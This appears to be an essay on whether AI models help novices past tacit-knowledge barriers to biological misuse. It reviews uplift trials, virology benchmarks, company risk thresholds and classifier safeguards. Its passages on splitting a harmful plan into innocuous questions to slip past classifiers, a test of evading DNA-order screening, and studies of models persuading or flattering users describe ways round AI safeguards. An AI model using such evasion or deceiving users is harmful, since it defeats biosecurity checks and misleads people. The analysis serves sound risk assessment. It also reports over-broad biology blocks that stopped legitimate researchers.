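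Jia and colleagues at SecureBio are closer to Brent and McKelvey's position, but they don't dismiss tacit knowledge altogether. They place it on a spectrum from routine execution, which people can learn by following instructions and practising, to expert judgement, which can take years to develop and usually requires a mentor. Some skills are quick to learn even though they are hard to put into words, and some expert judgement isn't needed to cause a dangerous outcome. They therefore want to know which skills are both necessary for that outcome and hard for a novice to acquire.

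Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on the RAND paper, explains that Brent and McKelvey count knowledge as tacit only while people can't easily put it into words. By that definition, a model can never convey tacit knowledge, because anything it conveys has become explicit. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that scientists can put some tacit knowledge into words, but objects to treating all tacit knowledge as that kind.

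We can avoid arguing about definitions by asking how much of what stops people is information that someone could tell them. The British scientists who struggled to measure sapphire needed one sentence of advice about grease and then about a year of practice. A written test can cover only the advice. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a multiple-choice test of "tacit knowledge", with some questions meant to be obscure to anyone without hands-on experience. A passing score shows that a model can supply knowledge that experienced people have, but not whether a reader could use it.

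### Knowing, learning and succeeding

People often confuse three claims: that a model can give the right answer, that the user learns it, and that the user succeeds. Brent and McKelvey's conversations are evidence for the first. The researchers chose the questions and judged the replies themselves, using meta-knowledge and an ability to check answers that a novice would lack.

The British medical study by Bean and colleagues showed that the gap between a model's knowledge and its user's success can be large. The user's training doesn't always close it. In another study they cite, doctors with a model were only marginally better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

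Researchers would need to take the model away and see what people can still do to test whether users learn from it. Zhang and colleagues' study of computer-based tasks unintentionally came close to this, because its ten participants without technical backgrounds alternated between having models and having only the internet. If they had learned a great deal from the models, their scores with only the internet should have risen too, narrowing the measured difference between the two conditions. The difference remained large, but the questions varied so much that participants may have learned things they had no chance to use again.

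A user can also succeed without learning much. The cook might serve a decent dinner by following a model's directions one step at a time, then be unable to repeat it alone. Automation can further reduce the practical skill a user needs. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into molecular biology experiments. Tacit knowledge was still necessary, but it came from people other than the user, who built and configured the laboratory, prepared its supplies, dealt with some equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. Turner notes that the study does not establish that novices could do dangerous work this way.

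The Norwegian case is evidence that a determined person can sometimes learn and succeed without a teacher or a language model. We can't estimate from one success how often such people succeed, because those who try and give up rarely leave a record. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, the man's notes also show that written instructions were not enough and that he repeatedly had to solve unexpected problems. He seems to have acquired tacit knowledge through practice, so the case is better evidence that people can overcome this barrier alone than that the barrier doesn't exist.

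### Can a novice check the advice?

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point about wrong advice has good experimental support when users have only the conversation to judge the advice by. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with a model that argued for an assigned answer. In earlier conversations, the model had always argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others.

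| | Model with a record of being right | Model with a record of being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants saw the correct answer after each conversation | Persuaded 67% of the time | Persuaded 21% of the time |
| Participants did not see the correct answer | Persuaded 38% of the time | Persuaded 48% of the time |

People soon learned which model to trust when they got feedback, but without it they trusted the consistently wrong model at least as much as the reliable one. Jones and colleagues also found that true claims were more persuasive than false ones only when participants were already very confident in their own answer, which a novice seldom has good reason to be.

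This was a hard test. Jones and colleagues chose questions that people tend to get wrong (students in a trial run scored 47%, about the same as guessing), and each conversation lasted at most five minutes. They also instructed the models to persuade, whereas a model that makes an ordinary mistake has not been instructed to defend it.

A model can also mislead people by agreeing with their mistakes. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo and Kazemitabaar (2025) gave novices a problem-solving task with either a chatbot that endorsed their misconceptions or one that corrected them. People improved significantly with the chatbot that corrected them, yet they rated both as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% didn't notice the flattery.

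Novices can look for evidence outside the conversation. The cook could ask a second model how wide the duct should be, consult a builder, or install the duct and see whether the kitchen fills with smoke. Zhang and colleagues found that 83% of novices with models tried to verify the answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Many were still certain of wrong answers.

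A second model helps less the more often it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose two models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree they are right 94% of the time (64/68). If both are wrong 10% of the time, perhaps because they were trained on the same flawed sources, that figure falls to about 88% (70/80). If they always make the same mistakes, agreement adds nothing. When two models disagree, the cook knows that at least one is wrong, but not which.

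Some novices find cleverer ways to check a model's answers. One participant in Bean and colleagues' study seems to have withheld some information and later used it to test the model's suggestions. Others steered the conversation away from the model's mistakes. Non-experts can therefore sometimes detect errors, though the study covered everyday illnesses, which most adults know something about.

One attempt to give people better questions also had disappointing results. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people had to judge an AI consultant's answers to difficult specialist questions. Giving them AI-written guidelines for their research did not improve their performance, and in the first round those with guidelines did worse. The paper suggests that the guidelines may have distracted people from thinking critically themselves. Participants mostly spent no more than 20 minutes on their research,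 and better guidelines might have helped. Still, the result suggests that knowing what to ask doesn't by itself enable people to judge the answer.

The best way to check advice is often to try it. In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues let participants attempt each task as often as they liked, and on the second core task those who had produced a sample could get test results within 24 hours. Most still failed to complete it, with or without a model. A bad result shows that something is wrong but may not show what. Most learners could then ask someone knowledgeable, but an attacker who does so may attract attention.

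A novice doesn't always have to recognise a model's mistakes to benefit from its answers. If the model is right 90% of the time and a novice working alone would be right 30% of the time, the novice does better to follow all of its advice, including the tenth that is wrong. That may be why novices who deferred more to the models in Zhang and colleagues' study tended to score higher. Experts can make the mistake of rejecting good advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes earlier research in which novices were more easily misled by incorrect recommendations, while experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct ones, especially when these contradicted their first diagnosis.

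Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right that novices are bad at spotting errors, but how much this protects against misuse depends on how often the model makes mistakes. The protection weakens as models improve. It remains strongest for long projects, where even a low error rate can leave one serious mistake that nobody notices.

### Is expert judgement partly knowing what to ask?

Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, and some of that judgement looks like meta-knowledge. *Contextual Judgement in the Age of AI* (Turekian, Gabel and Martin, 2026) describes a hypothetical student who uses a model to assess a vaccination strategy. The analysis is clear and well supported, but it omits the intermittent electricity supply, unreliable refrigeration and low public trust that would almost certainly make the strategy fail.

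Most of this is a meta-knowledge gap, by the rough test of whether asking would have been enough. If somebody had asked about the electricity supply, the student could have looked it up. But Turekian and colleagues also include recognising which constraints are decisive. A student who knew about all three problems might still not know whether a generator would make the plan work or whether public distrust would make it fail anyway. That takes a sense of how much each problem matters, which is harder to supply by raising a question.

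If expert judgement is partly meta-knowledge, a model could lower part of this barrier without teaching hands-on skills. So far, as testers of the Mythos models found, models have been better at raising considerations than at ranking them, so users still have to decide which ones matter most.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that users with basic university-level training in biology may benefit more than complete beginners because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Hong and colleagues found no sign that previous experience changed how much models helped on the first core task, though everyone in their trial had so little experience that a difference would have been hard to see.

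### How hard are the routine skills?

SecureBio's argument also depends on routine skills being easy to acquire. Jia and colleagues point out that American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year take part in iGEM, a competition to engineer biological systems. Amateurs also work in community laboratories. Training materials are widely available, people can become competent at many tasks within weeks, and many procedures tolerate some error.

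These numbers show that many people can learn laboratory skills, but most of the graduates had teachers, working equipment and classmates to copy, so the numbers are weaker evidence about a novice working alone. They also show that many people already have the routine skills, and a barrier that stops only complete beginners gives no protection against those people. Brent and McKelvey similarly complained in a June 2025 draft that tests of AI overlook how much it might help people who are already skilled.

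The Active Site trial offers better evidence about people working alone. Its researchers expected the first core task to be difficult, because people usually learn it from a mentor and it was thought to rely heavily on tacit knowledge. More than half of the internet-only group completed it without a teacher or an AI model. This supports SecureBio's view that people have exaggerated the difficulty of at least some hands-on work. The other two core tasks were much harder, although a later reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues found that many failures on one of them came from choices made before the lab work began.

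Jia and colleagues have about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. This helps them judge what a procedure requires, but it may make it harder to remember being a beginner. Experts who forecast the trial's result overestimated how many beginners would succeed.

Outsiders also can't easily check the most important part of the argument, the claim that a dangerous outcome depends on only some of these skills. Defending that claim fully would require listing the skills that matter, and publishing the list would help an attacker. Readers therefore have to rely partly on the judgement of people who have seen the details, and those people disagree.

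They may also have different outcomes in mind. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers the whole process of developing a working weapon and criticises assessments that look only at its earliest stage. Jia and colleagues discuss the simplest route to misuse. Teamwork and organisation could be essential for a large programme and much less important for a small, crude attempt. Both could then be right, and evidence about one outcome shouldn't greatly reassure or alarm a reader who is mainly worried about the other.

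### After the first obstacle

If a model removes one obstacle, its users may still face the next one. Suppose 1,000 people want to open a restaurant. One in five asks all the right questions, one in five of those gets the right answers, and one in five of those can do the work, so eight people succeed. If a model raises the share who ask all the right questions to four in five and changes nothing else, 32 succeed.

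The number of successes has quadrupled, but 968 people still fail, most of them now at a later obstacle. It is correct both to call this a large increase in risk and to say that the remaining barriers stop nearly everyone. The increase would probably be smaller in practice, because people who don't know what to ask are also more likely to lack the skill to do the work.

Sandbrink also suggested in 2023 that more people may try a difficult task if models make it look more achievable. Twice as many attempts at the same success rate would mean twice as many successes on average. But more people might also waste their time or attract the authorities' attention, and nobody knows what the net effect would be.

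Knowledge held by teams is one of the later obstacles. Sandbrink suggested that models might reduce the need for this "communal" knowledge because they can draw on many disciplines, while leaving the need for muscle memory largely unchanged. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley means a team's knowledge of how to work together, which is harder for a model to supply. For example, a kitchen crew may know that one cook always underestimates how long the fish will take, and work around it. Nobody wrote this down, so no model could have learned it from published text. A model can replace some of what a colleague from another field knows, as the Procter & Gamble experiment found for planning, but a new team still has to learn how to work together.

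### What would settle it

Each side's argument makes predictions that researchers could test on harmless projects.

| Position | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Novices can't tell when a model is wrong (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley) | Novices catch serious errors about as often as trained people do, using checks available to anyone |
| Essential knowledge lives in teams (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley) | New teams with a model complete a long project about as well as teams that have worked together for years |
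| Words can carry most of what people need (Brent and McKelvey) | People with complete and correct instructions keep failing until somebody teaches them in person |
| Novices can learn the routine skills quickly, and much expert judgement is unnecessary (Jia and colleagues) | Beginners still fail at routine tasks after months of practice, or master them and still can't complete a simple project |

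Some evidence already counts against the extreme views that documents are enough or that hands-on skill always requires a teacher. The staff at Stepnogorsk had extensive documents and still needed the designers to visit, while the novices who completed Active Site's first core task had no teacher.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recommends studying what scientists can do with AI in their experiments and where they struggle. That would be useful, but it wouldn't show how well novices recognise bad advice. A trial could test this more directly by adding two groups to Active Site's design. One would receive instructions that experts had already checked, and the other would receive the same instructions and work beside an experienced person.

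If the checked instructions alone greatly raised the success rate, wrong or missing advice would have been the main obstacle, and better models could remove much of it. If only the group with a mentor improved, a lack of tacit knowledge would better explain the failures. Researchers could also plant a few errors in some participants' instructions and record who noticed them, how, and whether noticing changed what they did.

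## Do standard tests of models measure this barrier?

AI companies often use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with agreed answers, to judge how much a model could help with biological misuse. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, June 2025) found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests of this kind, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Benchmarks are easy to repeat and make it possible to compare models. But whoever wrote the questions has already worked out what to ask, which is the step that a meta-knowledge barrier makes difficult.

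Someone who writes the question "How wide should the extraction duct be for a kitchen with two fryers and a charcoal grill?" already knows that the kitchen needs a duct, that the width matters, and that the width depends on the equipment. A correct answer shows that a model knows the width, but not whether it would have mentioned the duct to a cook who asked about rent.

A rough calculation suggests how much this could matter. Suppose a cook thinks to ask about 30% of the things that matter, and a model answers 44% of questions correctly. The cook then gets correct help with 13% of what matters (0.3 × 0.44). With a model that answers 61% correctly, this rises to 18%. If a second 61% model also brings up half of the things the cook didn't ask about, the cook hears about 65% of what matters and gets correct help with 40% (0.65 × 0.61). The two 61% models have the same benchmark score, but the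 difference in how much they help the cook is far larger than the difference between the 44% model and the first 61% model.

A benchmark could test for this kind of help by giving models vague requests and scoring what they add, as PROPER did with medical questions. The usual format is multiple choice. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) points out that multiple-choice questions represent real threats poorly, because attackers face open-ended problems.

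### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is among the most widely used biology benchmarks, and Ho and Berg consider it much more informative than other common ones. SecureBio describes how it built the test in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. Sixty-eight virologists contributed more than 500 questions based on problems from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who had written them. SecureBio then removed any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322, about two thirds of them with an image. It also excluded a small amount of material it considered too hazardous.

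To get a human baseline, SecureBio gave virologists questions on the topics they said they knew best. They could use the internet and averaged 22.1%.

| Who answered | Correct answers on the VCT |
|---|---|
| Virologists, in their own areas | 22% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% |
| o3 | 44% |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 58% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | about 61% |

The last two scores come from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on December 2. The benchmark has changed a little since the earlier tests. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the benchmark's length as 279 questions. Small differences between old and new scores therefore mean little, but the overall rise is clear.

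GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61% on a new version of the VCT that SecureBio designed to make shortcuts harder, which suggests that the model isn't relying on quirks of the old questions. On SecureBio's other knowledge tests, it did slightly better than earlier models on human pathogens, but worse on molecular biology and on highly specialised biology. SecureBio describes these changes as mixed, with no distinct jump in ability. The scores exclude questions the model refused to answer, so they measure what it knows, not how much help the public could get from it.

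Virologists solve a larger share of the problems in their own laboratories than the experts' 22% suggests, because there they can look at the sample again, repeat the experiment or ask a colleague. The correct answer to each VCT question is the consensus of a few virologists, and individual virologists were worse at identifying it than SecureBio had expected. Models are good at this, perhaps because they have learned from the writings of many experts. A model that scores 61% is therefore much better than a typical virologist at written questions of this kind, but not necessarily nearly three times as good at virology.

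SecureBio accepts that asking such detailed questions already takes some expertise, but replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point of getting stuck, and that the VCT covers the problems that come next. This is a good reply for people who know they are stuck, but a beginner may not know to ask about a problem that hasn't appeared yet. For example, a cook will ask about ventilation once the kitchen fills with smoke, but may not think of it when choosing a building.

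SecureBio's selection of questions makes the VCT even less suitable for measuring meta-knowledge. SecureBio dropped any question whose answer a non-expert could find online after seeing the question. But those questions represent the clearest meta-knowledge gaps, because the person only needed to know what to ask. SecureBio would have dropped the question about the landlord and the duct, since the cook could have found the answer in the lease. The rule had a good reason behind it, since a model provides little uplift by answering such questions, but it leaves the test with very few questions that are easy to answer and hard to think of.

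### What a score can predict

High scores have not been a good guide to what novices can do with a model's help. The model o3 outscored 94% of the virologists on matched questions, but in Active Site's laboratory trial, novices with o3 and similar models completed the core tasks no more often than novices with only the internet. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* notes a similar mismatch in earlier work. GPT-4 answered 60% to 75% of the questions in a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, but studies of several models from that period found no significant uplift. Those studies were small enough to miss a modest benefit, so the scores may have indicated some uplift, but they clearly didn't mean that a novice with the model could work like an expert.

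Ho and Berg argue that a low score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, while a high score is ambiguous. I expect a low score to be less reassuring about meta-knowledge than about expertise.

A model that fails every hard virology question might still remind a beginner of several ordinary things they had forgotten. Such reminders don't require advanced knowledge, any more than knowing that a restaurant needs ducts does.

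Critics think benchmarks leave out too much. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, by Peppin and colleagues, recommends studying how models affect every stage of causing harm, including access to materials and facilities, instead of concentrating on what models know about biology. It also calls for experiments with clear controls and realistic conditions. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a review of hundreds of papers that focuses on what these tests measure and how far that is from an estimate of real-world risk. A test that leaves out part of the problem can make a model look either more or less dangerous than it is. Brent and McKelvey worry about the second error, that inadequate benchmarks may make people feel safer than they are.

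Inconsistent reporting makes the scores harder to use. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), the reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and o3 all included a version of the VCT. Only the Gemini report gave labelled confidence intervals, but it left out the human baseline. Without that baseline, readers can't tell whether a score of 38% is good.

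Developers reply that the tests are meant as early warnings. OpenAI called its 2024 experiment on planning an "early warning system". When it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it activated its safeguards for models with high biological capability. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* says the company did this as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Two months earlier, Anthropic had given a similar reason for its stronger protections on Claude Opus 4, saying it could no longer clearly rule out the risk. On this view, a benchmark only has to show when a model deserves closer attention.

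That is a sensible use for a cheap test, since overlooking a dangerous model could be much worse than taking unnecessary precautions. But the VCT has largely served this purpose already. The first model to beat the median virologist came out in February 2024, and a rise from 58% to 61% gives a developer little new reason to act. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that may be relevant to real risks. Harder tests can remain useful as warnings for longer, but they still supply the questions, so they don't measure whether someone would know what to ask.

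### Covering a whole process

The Biothreat Benchmark Generation project tries to fix a different weakness. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) argue in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* that most benchmarks are collections of scattered questions, so the total score can mislead. Suppose a model correctly answers only 25 of 100 questions about restaurants. If those 25 cover everything involved in getting an alcohol licence, the model can guide a cook through the whole process, and its 25% score understates how useful it is. The score can also exaggerate progress. If 15 of the questions depend on understanding ventilation, a model that has improved only at ventilation may gain 15 points.

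The project therefore links each question to the part of the process it concerns, which lets evaluators see where a model would help most. It also accounts for differences in attackers' skill and for practical matters outside biology. So far it covers only bacterial threats. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers reduced more than 7,000 candidate questions to 1,010, partly by judging whether each was a good indicator of uplift. They then tried the questions on one model and had people evaluate its answers. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) concludes from this pilot that the benchmark is a workable way to assess a model's risk quickly and find its main sources. A pilot with one model can't show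 whether people achieve more with models that score higher.

This design comes closer to testing integration, but the researchers still supply the list of questions, which a person facing a meta-knowledge barrier would lack. Evaluators could instead give a model only the overall goal and count how many items on the list its answer includes without prompting.

The list may also have gaps. Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody involved in writing these benchmarks has ever planned a biological attack, so the writers have to reason from past cases. Like the mechanics in the fault-tree experiments, they may not notice what is missing. If a model raised a useful point the writers had overlooked, its score would not change.

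### Starting from a goal

Some newer tests give a model a goal and let it work out the steps. In one of SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, the model had to reproduce published biological AI tools from the scientific papers about them. A version without safeguards scored between 77.9% and 106.6% depending on the task, sometimes exceeding the published results. On a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, it scored 69.8%, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%.

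An agent needs some meta-knowledge to finish a long task, because nobody tells it which problems to look for. But when the task is based on a published paper, much of the planning is already done, because the paper describes what to build and roughly how. A model that can finish a task alone may still be poor at telling a user what to watch out for.

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes an OpenAI exercise that came closer to testing meta-knowledge. Two leading experts in pandemic science used GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards. They kept their prompts short and open-ended to imitate an attacker without specialist knowledge who is looking for ideas. They judged the model weak at this kind of open-ended thinking and found that it struggled to combine known concepts into something new.

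Withholding expert detail from the prompts is a good way to see what a model contributes by itself. But unlike a beginner, an expert who writes short prompts knows which replies are worth following up and can't easily set that knowledge aside. The exercise was also mainly about novel ideas, and an uncreative model can still remind people of ordinary things they have overlooked.

### A direct test in a harmless field

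Researchers could measure the barrier more directly by giving people a broad goal without a list of topics, then counting the topics they think of. For example, participants might get the floor plan of an empty shop, a budget and two weeks to plan a restaurant with forty seats.

Before the test, several experienced restaurateurs would separately list what a plan must deal with, then agree on a common list and mark the items that could make the business fail. Suppose the list has 20 items. The restaurateurs should be able to add good points that only participants raised, since the list may be incomplete.

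The participants would include complete newcomers, people with related experience such as caterers, and restaurant owners. Researchers would randomly assign people within each group to work with the internet alone, the internet and a good published checklist, or the internet and a model. They would include the checklist because it is harder to beat than an ordinary search.

Graders who didn't know which tools people had used would then check each plan against the list. Conversation records would show whether the participant or the model raised each point first, and whether the participant ignored a good suggestion. The graders should also count irrelevant points, because otherwise a model could score well just by listing many warnings.

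Suppose newcomers with the checklist deal with 8 of the 20 points on average, newcomers with a model deal with 12, and owners with the checklist deal with 16. The model has then closed half the gap between newcomers and owners, since (12 − 8)/(16 − 8) = 0.5. But if the four extra points are all minor, the newcomers' restaurants may fail just as often as before. The researchers should therefore report the critical points separately, especially since testers have found models better at raising considerations than at ranking them.

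The test would be much more informative with another group of newcomers, who would get the experts' 20 questions without the answers, along with ordinary internet access. If they did nearly as well as the owners, not knowing what to ask would have been the main obstacle. If they did badly, they must have lacked something else, such as the judgement to use what they found.

A study that counts considerations also needs fewer participants than one that counts successes. If individual totals have a standard deviation of 4 points, researchers would need about 63 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 2 points. A laboratory trial like Active Site's would need several times as many for the same chance of detecting a doubling of its low success rate.

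The result might not apply to biology. People have written a great deal about opening restaurants, including what went wrong, so most of the 20 points probably appear many times in a model's training data. A model may do worse in a field where people rarely write down their mistakes. Researchers could check by repeating the test in several harmless fields, some with plenty of published advice and others with very little, and measuring how quickly the model's advantage shrinks as advice becomes scarcer.

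## What safeguards apply when each single question looks harmless?

Suppose a town bans new restaurants and tells its librarians not to help anyone plan one. Somebody asks a librarian how to read a commercial lease, and later asks about extraction fans, shift rotas and the wholesale price of fish. A hairdresser might have asked about the lease, and a factory manager about the fans. The questions suggest a restaurant only when taken together, and even then they could come from a caterer, whose business is legal.

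AI companies have the same two problems in biology. Someone can spread a plan across many ordinary questions, and even the complete set may look like legitimate research, because a vaccine developer needs much of the same knowledge as an attacker. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case outside biology, in which a procurement manager in Russia used the company's Claude models to source goods with both civilian and military uses. Anthropic found this kind of activity particularly hard to identify because each request for a quote or search for a supplier looked mundane.

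However, someone who divides a plan into separate questions gets less help from the model. A cook who asks ten questions without mentioning a restaurant will get ten answers, but the model has little reason to bring up the ventilation duct. Hiding a project's purpose therefore removes much of the help with meta-knowledge, and anyone who can break the project into the right questions already has much of that knowledge. Experts should be the hardest users for safeguards to detect, but they also need this kind of help least. This protection is partial because a model may guess the project from a few details, and advice about an innocent project can apply to a harmful one.

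### What the companies have promised

Companies rely partly on the results of trials and benchmarks to decide how strong their safeguards need to be. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons with catastrophic potential and use them. It reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is the main barrier to developing novel ones.

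The policy describes CB-2 in terms of a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The team would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon would have to be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

At CB-1, Anthropic promises to use classifiers, separate programs that check conversations and block or flag hazardous ones. It also promises to test continually for weaknesses and guard against theft of the model. At CB-2, it would extend protections at least this strong to a wider range of uses and advise policymakers on detecting the most worrying threats early.

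The new CB-2 wording took effect on July 8, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presented the change in August. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the old threshold covered models that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers. Anthropic says its models may already give such attackers significant uplift but don't meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, Anthropic might have had to conclude that its models had crossed the threshold.

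A model that raised most of the considerations a team had overlooked would clearly be a significant help, but it would meet the new threshold only if the team no longer needed the specialist at all. The meta-knowledge barrier could therefore fall a long way before a model reached CB-2.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts AI replacing scarce experts as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. Mowshowitz also expects AI companies to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it hasn't. If so, the thresholds only roughly predict what a company will do, and outsiders can't hold the company to them very firmly.

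The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two similar levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it meaningfully helps people with basic technical training make known threats. It is Critical mainly if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat. OpenAI says it won't release a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and that a Critical model also needs such safeguards during development.

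Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 abilities but not CB-2. Mythos 5.2 also stayed below CB-2. OpenAI has applied its High safeguards for biology since ChatGPT agent in July 2025. TokenFeed's *OpenAI's fastest model is now a biosecurity concern* reports that GPT-5.5 Instant later became the first of the company's fast "Instant" models to get the High rating. OpenAI (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity, which is rated separately from biology.

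These safeguards are mostly voluntary promises. Anthropic used to commit itself to keeping its models' risks acceptable whatever its competitors did. Its current policy separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. That may be true, but every developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them is bound.

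### Checking the conversation

A classifier can check the model's replies as well as the user's requests, which matters for meta-knowledge because the hazardous part of a conversation may be something the user never mentioned. Developers also train the models to detect danger. OpenAI's *Safety Overview* says that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than its predecessor when the risk comes from "the broader context rather than an explicit request".

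Even a very accurate classifier will mostly flag innocent people, because attackers are so rare. Suppose that a million biology conversations include ten from people planning an attack, and that a classifier catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag about 10,000 conversations, of which about ten are dangerous. A less sensitive classifier would raise fewer false alarms, but it may miss some of the ten.

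Blocking questions broadly also affects legitimate users. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, with almost all biology queries blocked. When a classifier flagged a query, the system passed it to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, even for people with no interest in biology.

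Such a broad block is one of the few safeguards that directly address harmless-looking questions, because the classifier doesn't have to work out which ones belong to a dangerous plan. It also stops many people who are doing nothing wrong. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that under 5% of sessions triggered the safeguards on average, but that figure covers all users, and biologists presumably triggered them far more often. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task.

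In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier with more detailed rules about what to allow, after consulting experts inside and outside the company. In its tests, the number of biology queries passed to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Patients can now ask about their lab results, students can ask about coursework, and doctors get more help with clinical questions.

Scientists gained much less. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. Many of the people developing vaccines and treatments are among those who work closest to the danger and so face the most restrictions. Delaying their work can also lead to deaths, though nobody has published an estimate that would let us compare those deaths with the reduction in risk.

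The narrowing also lets more ordinary biology questions reach the strongest model, and some of them could in principle be parts of a harmful plan. But blocked queries go to Opus 5, which still answers them, so the block denies an attacker only the stronger model's advantage over Opus 5. That advantage may be large for difficult judgements and small for a simple reminder.

### Checking the person

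A company can also review an account over time. Flagged conversations from several weeks may form a pattern that none of them shows alone, and staff can ban the user. This requires keeping records. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says using Fable models means accepting 30 days of data retention by default, for safety monitoring. Researchers with confidential data may object to this, so Anthropic is developing a system that would run the monitoring on data stored in a customer's own infrastructure.

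Verified access relies less on reading conversations, because a reviewer can consider where someone works and what they are working on. This is better evidence of their purpose than whether one of their questions sounds suspicious. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, for example, gives approved researchers more permissive safeguards and access to Mythos. Anthropic expanded the programme shortly before releasing Mythos 5.2.

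Programmes like this favour people at established institutions. An independent researcher, or one at a small university in a country the company doesn't serve, may have an equally good reason to use the model but no easy way to prove it. Verification also can't exclude every insider, so companies still need to monitor approved users. The FBI attributed the 2001 letter attacks to a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, who would presumably have passed most such checks. A later National Academy of Sciences review found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the material came from.

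### Five scientists' cases

Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes five cases in which researchers used Claude for work that could have supported biological weapons. The company withheld the names of the researchers, their institutions and their countries.

| Who was involved | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|
| Virologists with links to civilian and military institutions, who used a platform serving dozens of researchers | Why apparently civilian work was to take place at a military institute |
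| A researcher with a credible institutional background, who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks | Whether the work, which was at an early stage, would serve public health or something else |
| Someone writing a grant application for a state-associated infectious disease laboratory | Whether anyone would use the results for harm, since they could serve either purpose |
| A researcher in a state-supported programme with an explicit medical aim | Whether the programme's backers wanted only medicines |
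| A researcher in a national research programme | Why the researcher kept parts of the official progress reports vague |

Anthropic banned the accounts and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. It also told governments and other AI companies about the shared platform. The platform's operator regained access within days, and Anthropic was still banning connected accounts when it published the report.

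Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company could not determine whether the research was legitimate. Gounder (2026) quotes the biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz in *Anthropic report*. He says that all five projects concerned current public health threats, so studying them isn't suspicious on its own. Koblentz would want to see each researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations and funding, and other evidence that the country has a weapons programme.

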